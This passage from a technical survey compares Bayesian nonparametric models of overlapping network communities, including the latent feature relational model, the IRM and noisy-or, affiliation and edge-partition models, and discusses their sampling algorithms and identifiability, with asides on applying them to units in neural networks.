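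"Nonparametric Latent Feature Models for Link Prediction" either fitted memberships to each relation separately and averaged the scores, or fitted one membership table to all the relations. It started the search for the latent feature relational model (LFRM) either from a random table or from a partition found by a short run of the infinite relational model (IRM).

| Model | Countries, separate | Countries, shared | Kinship, separate | Kinship, shared |
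|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFRM, started from IRM | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.935 | 0.918 |
| LFRM, random start | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.944 | 0.707 |
| IRM | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.894 |
| Mixed membership blockmodel | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.914 |

With separate tables, the LFRM had a small but clear lead. With a shared table, it led only when it started from the IRM's partition. Even then, its lead over mixed membership on the kinship data was 0.004, well within the reported error of about 0.01. Covariates also raised the country scores. Without them, the LFRM's score with a shared table fell to 0.871, and its lead over mixed membership was again smaller than the error.

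The difference was much larger on the third network, which links researchers who wrote a paper together for one of the first 17 NIPS conferences, a machine learning meeting now called NeurIPS. Miller and colleagues kept the 234 researchers with the most co-authors, again hid 20 per cent of the pairs and used no covariates. The LFRM scored 0.951 from the IRM start and 0.947 from a random start, compared with 0.891 for the IRM and 0.871 for mixed membership.

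AUC can make predictions look better than they are when links are rare. According to a later analysis, this network has 598 links among its 27,261 pairs, so a 20 per cent test set contains about 120 links and 5,330 non-links. The LFRM's AUC of 0.951 means that, on average, about 260 non-links rank above a hidden link, compared with about 580 for the IRM's AUC of 0.891. The LFRM makes fewer than half as many of these ranking errors, but a list of its most confident predictions could still contain many pairs who never wrote together.

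*Max-Margin Nonparametric Latent Feature Models for Link Prediction* (2016) trains the LFRM more directly for prediction. It replaces the usual likelihood with a hinge loss, which penalises pairs on the wrong side of the boundary between links and non-links, or too close to it. The model still infers the number of communities. Researchers who want to identify the communities, not just predict links, have less reason to prefer this training goal, because even the original LFRM can predict links perfectly with the wrong memberships.

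### When two objects share two communities

In the mixed membership blockmodel, averaging over the groups that two objects may draw gives the link probability

P(y_ij = 1) = Σ_g Σ_h π_ig B_gh π_jh

where π_ig is object i's share in group g and B_gh is the link probability between groups g and h. This is a weighted average of the entries in B, so sharing a second community can never raise the probability above the largest entry.

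Mørup, Schmidt and Hansen (2011), in *Infinite Multiple Membership Relational Modeling for Complex Networks*, keep the IBP prior but treat shared memberships as separate chances to form a link. For each community k of object i and each community l of object j, there is a probability ρ_kl that the pair produces a link. The objects remain unlinked only if every one of these chances fails:

P(y_ij = 1) = 1 − Π_k Π_l (1 − ρ_kl)^(z_ik z_jl)

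Statisticians call this a *noisy-or*. The full version also includes a term for links that arise by chance or from known attributes.

The table compares the three rules when two pure members of the same community link with probability 0.73. In the noisy-or model, there are no links between different communities. In the LFRM, the weight between A and B is 0. In the mixed membership model, units 6 and 7 have shares of one half.

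| Model | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 6 | Units 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed membership blockmodel | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| LFRM | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Noisy-or | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

The models differ in whether they predict denser or sparser links where two communities overlap. *Structure and Overlaps of Communities in Networks* (2012) tests this on six large social, collaboration and information networks whose members state which communities they belong to. Links were denser in the overlaps than in the rest of the communities. The overlaps also contained hubs, which are nodes with very many links, and these hubs were connected to most members of a community.

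The paper claims that existing models could not capture such dense overlaps. In the example above, this is true of mixed membership but not of the LFRM, which gives a pair that shares two communities a link probability of 0.99. Ball, Karrer and Newman (2011), in *An efficient and principled method for detecting communities in networks*, thought instead that most earlier models of overlap forced the shared region to be denser, and doubted that real networks always look like this. The survey of six networks supports the denser pattern for communities that people join and name. Groups of units inside a neural network could follow either pattern.

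### Affiliation models

To explain dense overlaps, *Structure and Overlaps of Communities in Networks* proposes the *community-affiliation graph model*. Each community k has a probability p_k of linking any two of its members, and communities act independently:

P(y_ij = 1) = 1 − Π (1 − p_k), with one factor for each community that i and j share

In an affiliation model, each community that two units share gives them an independent chance to link. If these chances are p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.4, two units that share both communities link with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This is the noisy-or model of Mørup and colleagues with no links between different communities. Placing an IBP prior on the membership matrix Z allows the number of communities to be inferred from the network.

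A rule of this kind is easy to interpret because each link has at least one community that could have caused it, whereas a link in the LFRM may result from a balance of positive and negative weights. However, a new membership can never make a link less likely, so an affiliation model cannot use a single negative weight to represent the two distant places in the friendship example. *PieClam* (2024), a recent model in this family, uses both inclusive and exclusive communities. The paper's review of related work describes models with negative affiliations, as well as BigClam, which replaces zeros and ones with continuous strengths and runs efficiently on large networks with few links.

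### The same predictions from fewer communities

The noisy-or also reduces computation. The log probability that two objects are not linked is Σ_k Σ_l z_ik z_jl log(1 − ρ_kl). Summing this over all pairs requires only the size of each community, because communities k and l contribute log(1 − ρ_kl) times the number of pairs with one object in each. The algorithm then corrects for the pairs that are linked or unobserved, so it never has to visit the non-links one by one.

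The logistic function in the LFRM doesn't split up in this way, so the algorithm must calculate a probability for every pair. The largest network that Mørup and colleagues analysed links words that occur together. It has 13,314 words and about 89 million pairs but only 148,038 links, so the saving is roughly a factor of 600.

They first tested their model on an artificial network with ten communities, in which each object belonged to two. The model found the ten communities, while the IRM found 25 groups, one for each combination of memberships in the data. The IRM could still represent the same network, but a symmetric table of link probabilities has 325 entries for 25 groups, compared with 55 for ten communities.

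The researchers then ran both models on five real networks, hiding 2.5 per cent of the links and an equal number of non-links. The table gives the average number of groups or communities each model found.

| Network | Objects | IRM groups | Overlapping communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 2,284 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Erdős collaborations | 5,534 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
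| Word associations | 10,299 | 58.6 | 15.6 |
| Words in news reports | 13,314 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The overlapping model needed significantly fewer communities than the IRM on every network except the last, where the difference was not significant. Overall, it predicted hidden links no better than the IRM, but it did better than simpler partition models on most of the networks. These simpler models allow only a single probability for all links between different groups, so they cannot describe overlap indirectly through a pattern of links between groups.

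A good link prediction score, whether for the IRM or for an overlapping model, is therefore not evidence of whether objects have one membership or several, because with enough data a partition with one group for each combination of memberships can predict just as well as an overlapping model. A researcher looking for shared units needs another reason to prefer the overlapping description, such as its smaller number of communities or results from experiments on the units.

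### Communities with subgroups

Some memberships exclude each other. A student may belong to a college and play a sport, but usually belongs to only one college. The LFRM can represent this with a column for each college, but its prior does not contain the rule that a student has only one. Palla, Knowles and Ghahramani (2012), in *An Infinite Latent Attribute Model for Network Data*, build the rule into the prior. An IBP determines which broad communities an object belongs to, such as "has a college" or "plays a sport". Within each of these, a Chinese restaurant process puts the object in exactly one subgroup. The link probability is

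P(y_ij = 1) = σ(Σ_m z_im z_jm w_m(c_im, c_jm) + s)

Here c_im is object i's subgroup within community m, the weight w_m depends on the two subgroups, and s is a constant. Only communities that both objects belong to contribute. If one community includes everyone, the model is essentially the IRM. If each community has a single subgroup, the model is an LFRM in which different communities do not interact.

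*Relational Learning and Network Modelling Using Infinite Latent Attribute Models*, a longer version of the work by Palla, Knowles and Ghahramani, illustrates the idea with the fictional school Hogwarts, using a noisy-or instead of the logistic function. Every student belongs to a house, and two students from the same house are friends with probability 0.8. A Gryffindor and a Ravenclaw are friends with probability 0.2. Some students also belong to a secret club, Dumbledore's Army, whose members are friends with probability 0.9. Two Gryffindors in the club are therefore friends with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, and a Gryffindor and a Ravenclaw in the club are friends with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

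In the 2012 paper, Palla and colleagues tested the model on the NIPS authors and on 156 yeast genes. The gene data come from experiments that delete genes singly and in pairs and measure how well the cell folds its membrane proteins. Two genes are linked if deleting both has an effect that the single deletions do not predict. Researchers could use the same design on a neural network by ablating pairs of units.

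| Model | Authors, AUC | Authors, log likelihood | Genes, AUC | Genes, log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.957 | −0.086 | 0.865 | −0.467 |
| LFRM | 0.963 | −0.055 | 0.847 | −0.422 |
| Subgroups, six communities | 0.991 | −0.032 | 0.940 | −0.360 |
| Subgroups, number inferred | 0.991 | −0.032 | 0.992 | −0.265 |

The log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the hidden outcomes, so values closer to zero are better. On the genes, the LFRM ranked pairs less accurately than the IRM but had a better log likelihood. The choice of score can therefore change whether a model with overlap ranks above one without.

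The model with subgroups typically found about 30 communities among the genes, with three to five subgroups each. Palla and colleagues report that more of the communities matched known gene properties than expected by chance. In one community, for example, 10 of the 41 genes in the first subgroup were involved in ligand binding, compared with 21 of 27 in the second and 2 of 20 in the third.

### Strengths instead of zeros and ones

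A table of zeros and ones treats all members of a community alike. Ball and colleagues instead treat each community z as a colour of link and give each object i a non-negative number θ_iz for that colour. The expected number of links of colour z between i and j is θ_iz θ_jz, and an object belongs to several communities if it has links of several colours. If every pair that shares a community in the six-unit example were linked, unit 6 would have three links in A's colour and two in B's.

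The algorithm starts with random strengths and alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each link has each colour:

q_ij(z) = θ_iz θ_jz / Σ_y θ_iy θ_jy

The method then updates each object's strengths from the expected colours of its links. Only linked pairs need a colour, so the method is fast, and Ball and colleagues used it on a network with more than 4 million nodes and 40 million links. The user has to choose the number of communities, and the method gives a single best estimate of each strength.

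Zhou (2015), in *Infinite Edge Partition Models for Overlapping Community Detection and Link Prediction*, turns a similar idea into a Bayesian model that infers the number of communities without an IBP. Each object has a positive strength φ_ik in each community, and each pair of communities has a rate λ_kl. Two objects have a link if they interact at least once, and the number of interactions follows a Poisson distribution:

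P(y_ij = 1) = 1 − exp(−Σ_k Σ_l φ_ik λ_kl φ_jl)

The prior over communities is a *gamma process*, approximated in practice by K possible communities, each with an importance r_k drawn from Gamma(γ₀/K, 1/c₀). As in the derivation of the IBP, dividing γ₀ by K makes most communities negligible as K grows. A pair without a link has no interactions to divide among communities, so most of the computation grows with the number of links.

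A simpler version links objects i and j only through communities they share, with probability 1 − exp(−Σ_k r_k φ_ik φ_jk). If each φ is 0 or 1, this becomes the affiliation model with p_k = 1 − e^(−r_k). Zhou's affiliation model replaces the IBP with a prior that gives each object its own probability of membership.

Zhou compared the models on four networks, hiding 20 per cent of the pairs. Because links were rare, he also reported the area under the *precision-recall curve*, which depends more on how many of the top predictions are real links. In the table, higher values are better, and a dash means the network was too large for the available code and computing resources.

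| Model | 230 proteins | 234 NIPS authors | 2,361 yeast proteins | 2,037 NIPS authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.503 | 0.668 | 0.188 | 0.207 |
| Affiliation, zeros and ones | 0.334 | 0.584 | 0.123 | 0.235 |
| Palla's model with subgroups | 0.369 | 0.679 | — | — |
| Strengths, shared communities only | 0.401 | 0.742 | 0.249 | 0.471 |
| Strengths, any pair of communities | 0.566 | 0.729 | 0.263 | 0.449 |

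The affiliation model and the simpler strength model use the same formula for links, and the strength model scored better on all four networks. Some of the improvement may come from differences in how many links each object has, since a large φ can represent a popular object as well as a committed member. Still, the comparison suggests that recording membership only as zeros and ones loses useful information. An IBP model can recover it by adding a separate table of strengths or, as in the full LFRM, a term for each object's popularity.

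Links between different communities mattered for the 230 proteins but not for the co-authors. In Zhou's example of such links, tigers and bears both hunt deer but rarely each other, so predators can form a group without links among themselves. A circuit could have this structure too, if several heads send information to the same later heads. An affiliation model would put the senders and receivers in one community and predict nonexistent links among the senders.

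### One network, three sets of scores

Three research groups analysed the network of 234 NIPS authors and hid 20 per cent of the pairs. Their AUC scores differed.

| Model | Miller and colleagues | Palla and colleagues | Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.891 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| LFRM | 0.951 | 0.963 | — |
| Palla's model with subgroups | — | 0.991 | 0.917 |
| Strengths, shared communities only | — | — | 0.950 |

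The IRM scored about 0.06 higher in the two later papers, which removes nearly all of the LFRM's original lead. In the only direct repetition, Palla and colleagues found a lead of 0.007, less than the reported error of 0.015 in the LFRM's score. Their IRM algorithm could split or merge whole groups in one step, which makes it easier to find a good partition. A less thorough search may explain part of the IRM's low score in the original test.

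The model with subgroups scored 0.991 in its original test and 0.917 in Zhou's. Zhou notes that the model's published code includes links from objects to themselves in the test set by default. He removed these links, which may have been easy to predict. Differences in settings and random splits could also have contributed to the gap.

The case for overlap on this network is therefore weaker than the original gap of 0.951 to 0.891 suggests. The LFRM still does better than the IRM on log likelihood in Palla and colleagues' test, and on separate relations in the country and kinship data, but by much less than in the first co-author result.

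### Three benefits that do not require each other

Other models can provide each of the three features that people often credit to the IBP: allowing overlap, learning the number of communities and reporting uncertainty.

| Model | Overlap | Number of communities | Uncertainty about memberships |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFRM and other IBP models | full memberships | inferred | posterior samples |
| LFRM with an ordinary prior on K columns | full memberships | fixed | posterior samples |
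| IRM | none | inferred | posterior samples |
| Mixed membership blockmodel | shares | fixed | approximate posterior |
| Hierarchical Dirichlet version | shares | inferred | approximate posterior |
| Ball and colleagues | strengths | fixed | single estimate |
| Zhou | strengths | inferred up to a limit | posterior samples |

Communities can overlap under any prior on Z. None of the tests described here compares the LFRM with a version that has a fixed number of columns and an ordinary prior, so they do not show how much of the LFRM's performance depends on the IBP.

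One way to choose the number of communities is to fit several models and compare them. Airoldi and colleagues chose three groups of novices this way, using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. In *Efficient Online Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Relational Models*, Kim, Gopalan and colleagues instead infer the number within a mixed membership model. They repeatedly break a stick and use the pieces broken off, which the IBP construction discards, as the communities' overall frequencies. Each object's shares vary around those frequencies. This hierarchical Dirichlet model can have any number of communities, but each object's shares must still sum to one.

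On an artificial network with 1,000 nodes and 56 communities, Kim and colleagues started their algorithm with 100 or 200 communities. It removed unnecessary ones until it had close to 56. They also analysed 18,831 people and organisations in a database of business and government connections, and ranked them by a score for involvement in several communities:

bridgeness = 1 − √[K/(K − 1) × Σ_k (π_ik − 1/K)²]

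The score is 0 for an object that belongs to one community and 1 for an object with equal shares in all K. The former US Treasury secretaries Larry Summers and Robert Rubin scored high, while Wendy Neu, who had spent most of her career at one company, scored low. An object split equally between two communities scores 1 if the network has two communities and 0.33 if it has ten. Because the score depends on K, it cannot replace a count of memberships, and scores from networks with different numbers of communities are not directly comparable.

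Palla and colleagues come closest to measuring the value of learning the number of communities, because they ran their model both with six communities and with the number inferred. On the NIPS network, where the model inferred seven or eight communities, the AUC was 0.991 either way. On the gene data, where it inferred about 30, the AUC rose from 0.940 to 0.992. The fixed limit therefore did much more harm when it was far too low than when it was nearly right. A modeller who tried several fixed numbers might have obtained the same improvement. An inferred number also may not be reliable. On the NIPS network, the LFRM found 20 to 22 communities from one starting point and 38 to 44 from another.

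A posterior represents *uncertainty* whichever prior the modeller uses. To predict a link, Palla and colleagues average its probability over many tables drawn from the posterior. In the earlier calculation with the IBP prior, unit 6 belonged to B with probability 0.82, the total for "B only" and "both". If the link probability between units 4 and 6 is 0.73 when unit 6 belongs to B and 0.05 when it does not, the prediction is 0.82 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.61. A method that kept only the most probable table would predict 0.73.

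Airoldi and colleagues and Kim and colleagues approximate the exact posterior of their mixed membership models with a simpler distribution that treats many of the unknown quantities as independent. This makes large networks manageable but can understate the uncertainty. Even an exact posterior is correct only if the prior and the rule for links are correct. If shared units have sparser links than the LFRM's rule for links implies, for example, more data could raise the posterior probability of the wrong memberships. Scores for predicted links do not directly check this, because they do not measure how often a membership with a posterior probability of 0.9 is real.

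## Computing memberships, and whether the right ones are recovered

The posterior usually covers too many membership tables to calculate directly. Six units and two columns allow only 4,096 tables, but with the 234 NIPS authors and 20 columns, the number of tables has 1,409 digits. Algorithms therefore draw a sample of tables from the posterior or approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution. An algorithm may miss the tables with high posterior probability, and those tables may themselves be wrong.

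### One step of Gibbs sampling

*Gibbs sampling* starts with some table and redraws one entry at a time, keeping everything else fixed. After many rounds, the tables it visits are approximately draws from the posterior. For the LFRM, Miller and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Take a unit and treat it as the last customer at the buffet, which exchangeability allows.
2. For each community with m members among the other units, combine the prior probability of joining, m/N, with the likelihood of the observed links with and without the membership. Draw the new entry from the result.
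3. Delete any community that no other unit belongs to, and draw a number of new ones. The prior for this number is Poisson(α/N), again weighted by the likelihood.
4. After going through all the units, redraw the weights W.

In the six-unit example, suppose two units link with probability 0.73 if they share one community and 0.047 if they share none. Units 1 to 5 have their correct memberships, and the sampler redraws unit 6's membership in B. Two of the other five units belong to B, so the prior probability that unit 6 does is 2/6, and the prior odds are 0.5. Joining B changes only the predicted links to units 4 and 5. An observed link to either of them is about 15.4 times as probable if unit 6 belongs to B, and a missing link is 0.28 times as probable.

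| Unit 6 is linked to | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of belonging to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| units 4 and 5 | 238 | 119 | 0.99 |
| only one of them | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| neither | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Unit 6's membership in A has no effect here because the weight between A and B is zero. If that weight were −2, joining B would make unit 6's links to units 1 to 3 less likely, so having those links would be evidence against its membership in B. With unit 6 already in A and linked to all five units, its probability of belonging to B would then be 0.98 instead of 0.99.

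A partition model can put unit 6 in only one group. Suppose it uses the same link probabilities and a Chinese restaurant process prior with α = 1. If unit 6 is linked to all five other units, it joins A with probability 0.96 and B with probability 0.04. If it is in A, its two links to B can only be due to chance, and the five links have a combined probability of 0.0009, compared with 0.21 under a model that allows both memberships. An IRM can also learn new link probabilities for a new group. With a uniform prior between 0 and 1 on those probabilities, it puts unit 6 in a group of its own with probability 0.97.

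In step 3, with α = 1, the prior probability of no new communities for unit 6 is 0.85. The likelihood is harder to calculate than in the earlier steps, because a new community with one member affects links only through its weights with other communities, and those weights don't exist yet. Miller and colleagues approximate the likelihood by averaging over random values for the weights.

In step 4, the sampler proposes a small random change to each weight and accepts or rejects it, a method called *Metropolis–Hastings*. Suppose the weight of B with B is 4, its prior has a standard deviation of 2, and the proposal is 5. The three links among units 4, 5 and 6 become 1.75 times as probable, but the prior density falls to 0.325 of its former value. The sampler accepts the change with probability 1.75 × 0.325 = 0.57 and otherwise keeps the old weight.

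Griffiths and Ghahramani call this way of sampling an IBP posterior a heuristic. The order of the updates depends on the current table, which violates an assumption behind the proof that such samplers converge to the posterior.

### Why samplers get stuck

A sampler that changes one entry of the membership table at a time can have trouble reaching a good table. *Particle-Gibbs Sampling For Bayesian Feature Allocation Models* (2020) demonstrates this with two communities and a prior that strongly favours putting all the objects in the same one. The sampler started with the objects divided between the two. To move from one community to the other, an object must first belong to both or to neither, and both are improbable. The sampler stayed in its starting arrangement throughout the 100-second test. A sampler that redrew an object's whole row at once quickly moved all the objects into one community.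 But a row with K communities has 2^K possible values, so with 20 communities an exact row update has to compare about a million. Particle methods reduce this computation by building a limited number of candidate rows, one entry at a time.

*Split-merge moves* change whole columns. Suppose a sampler has divided community A into two communities, one with units 1 and 2 and the other with units 3 and 6, with a strong weight between them. The divided table makes the same predictions as the original, but with α = 1 its prior probability under the IBP is only a fifteenth as large. A merge corrects the error in one step, whereas Gibbs sampling has to move the units one by one. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe how Meeds and colleagues combined such moves with Gibbs steps in a closely related model. However, a random split or merge often fits the data badly, and the sampler then rejects it.

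A third remedy is *parallel tempering*, which runs several samplers at once and weakens the influence of the data in some of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics*, ran 11 samplers with the likelihood raised to the power 1/T, where T rose from 1 to about 6.2. At the highest temperature, a likelihood ratio of 238 would shrink to 2.4, so the sampler could easily leave a table that fits well. Neighbouring samplers sometimes swap tables, which lets the one at T = 1 reach tables it would rarely find alone. The method needs about 11 times as much computation as a single sampler.

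Miller and colleagues tried split-merge moves and tempering, but they found that a good starting table, such as the IRM's partition, helped most. The starting point still affected their results, although it should not once a sampler has run for long enough.

| Data | Communities, started from IRM | Communities, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 5–7 | 8–9 |
| Kinship | 9–11 | 13–19 |
| NIPS authors | 20–22 | 38–44 |

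Each run had 1,000 rounds, and the researchers discarded the first 200. On the NIPS network, the two starting points gave almost the same predictive score, even though one produced about twice as many communities. A researcher who used only random starts would have seen fairly consistent numbers and might have trusted them, so comparing runs is more informative when they start from very different tables.

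### Variational inference

*Variational inference* replaces sampling with optimisation. The common *mean-field* version treats the entries of Z as independent, gives each its own probability, and adjusts these probabilities until their product is as close as possible to the posterior. *Variational Inference for Latent Variable Models in High Dimensions* (2025) describes variational inference as typically orders of magnitude faster than sampling. It also develops a theory of the method's accuracy and applies it to the mixed membership blockmodel, but not to IBP network models.

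This independence is a problem for shared units. Suppose that, under the posterior, unit 6 belongs to exactly one of A and B, with equal probability. Independent membership probabilities can't represent this. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises an approximation that gives probability to tables the posterior rules out, so the algorithm chooses A or B and gives that choice a probability near one.

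*Discriminative Nonparametric Latent Feature Relational Models with Data Augmentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared a new sampler with the variational version of the max-margin LFRM. On 877 linked web pages, the sampler reached an AUC of 0.80 and the variational method reached 0.73. The independence assumption may not be the only reason for this gap, because the variational method was so slow that its results covered only runs with the maximum number of communities set below 20.

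### Samplers for larger networks

In a standard Gibbs sampler, redrawing one of a unit's memberships means checking its links to all the other units, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the time for each round. Sampling the weights takes additional time. Chen and colleagues introduce an extra variable for each pair of objects, chosen so that the weights have a normal distribution given these variables. This lets the sampler draw all the weights together without proposing and rejecting changes. But 40 communities have 1,600 weights, and drawing them jointly requires a covariance matrix with 2.56 million entries.

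For larger networks, they replace this draw with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. This method uses a random subset of pairs to estimate how the weights should change, moves them slightly in that direction and adds noise. On a network of 17,903 astrophysicists, it cut the time spent on weights from 47,390 seconds to 1,516. The total running time fell only from about 18 hours to 9, because redrawing the memberships now took 95 per cent of it.

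| Approach | Main cost or restriction | Largest network (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling, Miller and colleagues | checks every pair and explores slowly | 234 |
| Noisy-or, Mørup and colleagues | cannot use negative weights | 13,314 |
| Extra variables, Chen and colleagues | draws K² weights jointly | 17,903 |
| Extra variables with noisy gradients, Chen and colleagues | draws weights approximately | 196,591 |

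Chen and colleagues' largest network records friendships on the social website Gowalla. The run took 61 hours, or two hours when they allowed no weights between different communities. The sampler used only part of the network. For each link in the training data, they included ten randomly chosen non-links, about 19 million ordered pairs out of 39 billion. To improve prediction, they also counted each link ten times as much as a non-link. The resulting membership probabilities therefore differ from those of the ordinary LFRM posterior.

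Much current research on IBP priors addresses other problems. Neither *Extended feature allocation models* nor *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models* (2025) offers a sampler for larger networks.

### Different tables with the same links

Even a perfect sampler can return the wrong memberships if several tables explain the links equally well. Miller and colleagues tested the LFRM on two small artificial networks with known tables. When each object belonged to one community, half of the sampled tables matched the true table exactly and another quarter differed by one entry. When communities overlapped, only a quarter of the samples came within one entry of the true table. They examined one of the other samples at random and found that, with suitable weights, it predicted links as well as the true table did. They concluded that the communities their model infers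 will not in general be interpretable.

One cause is that a column can mark the items that lack a feature instead of those that have it. Griffiths and Ghahramani fitted an IBP model to 100 photographs, each showing up to four everyday objects. Each of the four most common columns matched one object perfectly, but three of them marked the photographs in which that object was missing.

The same can happen in a network model. Latouche, Birmelé and Ambroise (2009), in *Overlapping stochastic block models with application to the French political blogosphere*, study a model close to the LFRM. It has a fixed number of columns, and includes terms for how readily each community's members send and receive links. They show that, apart from exceptional parameter values, the links determine the table except for the order of its columns and whether each column is *inverted*, with all its zeros and ones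 exchanged.

For the six units, inverting B gives a column that contains units 1 to 3. In the full LFRM, every link probability stays the same if the constant c rises from −3 to 1 and the popularity terms of those three units are set to −4. The new table has two ones in each of the rows for units 1 to 3 and only one in the row for unit 6. If A is inverted as well, unit 6 has no memberships. The data therefore cannot determine whether unit 6 has two memberships, one or none.

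The IBP doesn't resolve this either. With α = 1, it assigns the same probability to the original table and the table with B inverted, and twice that probability to the table with both columns inverted. Only the priors on the constant, the weights and the popularity terms can favor the original table. An affiliation model avoids the problem because belonging to a community can never make a link less likely.

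Kaufmann, Bonald and Lelarge (2015), in *A Spectral Algorithm with Additive Clustering for the Recovery of Overlapping Communities*, found a different ambiguity in a model without popularity terms. The link probability in their model is Z_i B Z_jᵀ, where B is a table of non-negative numbers, so the probabilities from different communities add up. For example, six units might form three pairs, with link probability 0.6 within a pair and 0.3 between pairs. Three tables produce exactly these probabilities. The last column shows how the IBP with α = 1 divides its probability among them.

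| Table | Communities | Memberships per unit | Share of prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| each community contains two of the three pairs | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| each pair is a separate community | 3 | 1 | 0.77 |
| separate pairs plus a community of all six units | 4 | 2 | 0.13 |

If the numbers in B are fixed at the values that make the predictions equal, more link data would never change these shares. A researcher would see a posterior probability of 0.77 that no unit is shared, but that value would be determined entirely by the prior.

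*Detecting Overlapping Communities in Networks Using Spectral Methods* (2014) explains why overlap creates this difficulty. Two objects may be linked because they share many communities or because they belong to different communities that have strong ties to each other. Partitions don't have this problem, since each pair of groups has only one link probability.

### When the true memberships can be recovered

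Kaufmann and colleagues prove that their model is *identifiable* if the matrix B is invertible and every community has at least one *pure* member, which belongs to no other community. Identifiable means that the link probabilities determine the memberships up to column order. The original six-unit table meets the pure-member condition, since units 1 to 3 belong only to A and units 4 and 5 only to B. The first and third tables for the three pairs violate this condition.

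The second condition matters for neural networks because the theorem doesn't apply if every unit in a circuit also takes part in another circuit. In examples like the three pairs, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues would then return at best a partition, even though every unit may have two memberships. Researchers could use outside knowledge to rule out some of the alternatives, for example by requiring exactly three communities and two memberships per unit. Both requirements are necessary here, because the table with four communities also gives every unit two memberships.

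Under these conditions, Kaufmann and colleagues show that a version of their algorithm recovers all the communities with probability approaching one as the network grows. The average number of links per object must also grow, roughly as log n for n objects. The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of the table of links and infers the number of communities, but it uses no IBP prior and gives no posterior.

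More has been proved about recovering partitions. *Optimal recovery by maximum and integrated conditional likelihood* (2023) distinguishes *almost exact recovery*, in which the share of correctly placed objects approaches one, from *exact recovery*, in which every object is placed correctly with high probability. It cites a proof by van der Pas and van der Vaart that the partition with the highest posterior probability achieves exact recovery if the density of links is much greater than (log n)²/n. For 10,000 objects, that threshold is about 85 links per object.

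*Community detection in general stochastic block models* (2015) extends exact recovery to overlapping communities by treating each combination of memberships as a separate group. However, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that one must still work out which combination each group represents. With three communities, there are eight possible combinations and up to 40,320 ways to match them to eight groups. This matching is the central question for a study of shared units, because a group that links to both A and B could be their overlap or a third community with strong ties to each.

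Li and colleagues prove a result for the IBP when the data are measurements instead of links. Each of p objects has n measurements. In each measurement, every community adds a random amount to all its members, and each object also has its own noise. For example, the measurements could be the activity of p units on n prompts. The theorem concerns the *similarity matrix* ZZᵀ, whose entry for two objects is the number of communities they share. As n grows, the posterior for this matrix concentrates around the truth, provided that n grows faster than p and each community contains a shrinking fraction of the objects. Li and colleagues do not prove the same for Z, because different tables can have the same similarity matrix. For example, two of the tables for the three pairs have the same similarity matrix because, in both, units in the same pair share two communities and units in different pairs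 share one.

The diagonal of ZZᵀ contains each object's number of memberships, so in this model the posterior for that number also converges to the true value. But the theorem assumes that every community has the same known strength. If the strength were unknown, duplicating every column and halving the variance that each contributes would double every object's count without changing the data's distribution.

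Li and colleagues simulated 50 objects in ten communities of at most ten members each. They measured error as the largest singular value of the difference between the sampled and true similarity matrices. The average error fell from 16.3 with 20 measurements to 0.5 with 100. Large communities were harder to recover. With 100 measurements, the error averaged 0.2 when communities had at most ten members and 24.6 when they could have 25. In the second case, the sampler still found 11.2 communities on average, close to the true ten, so the number of communities can be almost correct even when the memberships are badly wrong.

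### Can the number of communities be trusted?

An estimate is *consistent* if it approaches the truth as the data grow. With an IBP prior, estimates of the number of communities may not be consistent. If a network has four real communities, adding more units to them doesn't create a fifth, but it raises the number of communities expected under the prior.

Ohn (2022), in *The convergent Indian buffet process*, tested this on measurements of 50 to 300 objects, generated from four hidden factors that play the role of communities. With a two-parameter IBP prior, the posterior mean overestimated the number of factors, and the error increased with the number of objects. Ohn's alternative prior, the *convergent Indian buffet process*, gave accurate estimates throughout. It draws the number of possible communities from a Poisson distribution with mean γ, then draws each community's membership probability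 from a fixed beta distribution. The expected number of occupied communities rises with the number of objects but never exceeds γ. The rows are still exchangeable.

The comparison was uneven, though, because with Ohn's settings the prior expected number of communities was about 18 for 50 objects and 34 for 300 under the IBP, but at most one under the alternative. Part of the IBP's error may therefore come from this high starting expectation rather than from its growth with the number of objects. The experiment also does not prove that the IBP is inconsistent, and it used measurements rather than links. It does show that researchers should check whether the inferred number of communities changes with α or with the number of units they include.

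Chen and colleagues found that their sampler gave similar numbers of communities from different random starts. This suggests that the sampler is stable, but not that the number is correct. Versions of their model with and without weights between communities also gave different numbers for the same network.

### Summarising many tables

A sampler returns hundreds or thousands of tables, and averaging them entry by entry can be misleading because the order of the communities can change between samples, which statisticians call *label switching*. Suppose one sample lists A first and B second, and the next lists them in the opposite order. The average gives units 1 to 5 a membership of one half in each column, although both samples place each of them in exactly one community.

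A common solution is to report a single table. According to *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011), researchers typically examine the sample with the highest posterior probability. This avoids label switching but leaves out the alternatives. If unit 6 belongs to B with probability 0.69, the table shows a one, as it would for 0.99. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2020) call summarising the posterior for Z a considerable challenge in *Estimating posterior inference quality of the relational infinite latent feature model*, but they found the traditional strategy reliable in experiments on artificial and real networks.

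Other summaries don't change when the columns are reordered. For each pair of units, a researcher can compute the proportion of samples in which the two share at least one community, or the average number they share. For a single unit, the proportion of samples in which it has two or more memberships estimates the probability that it is shared. However, the six-unit example shows that inversion may change these summaries.

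| Summary | True table | Columns swapped | B inverted | Both inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
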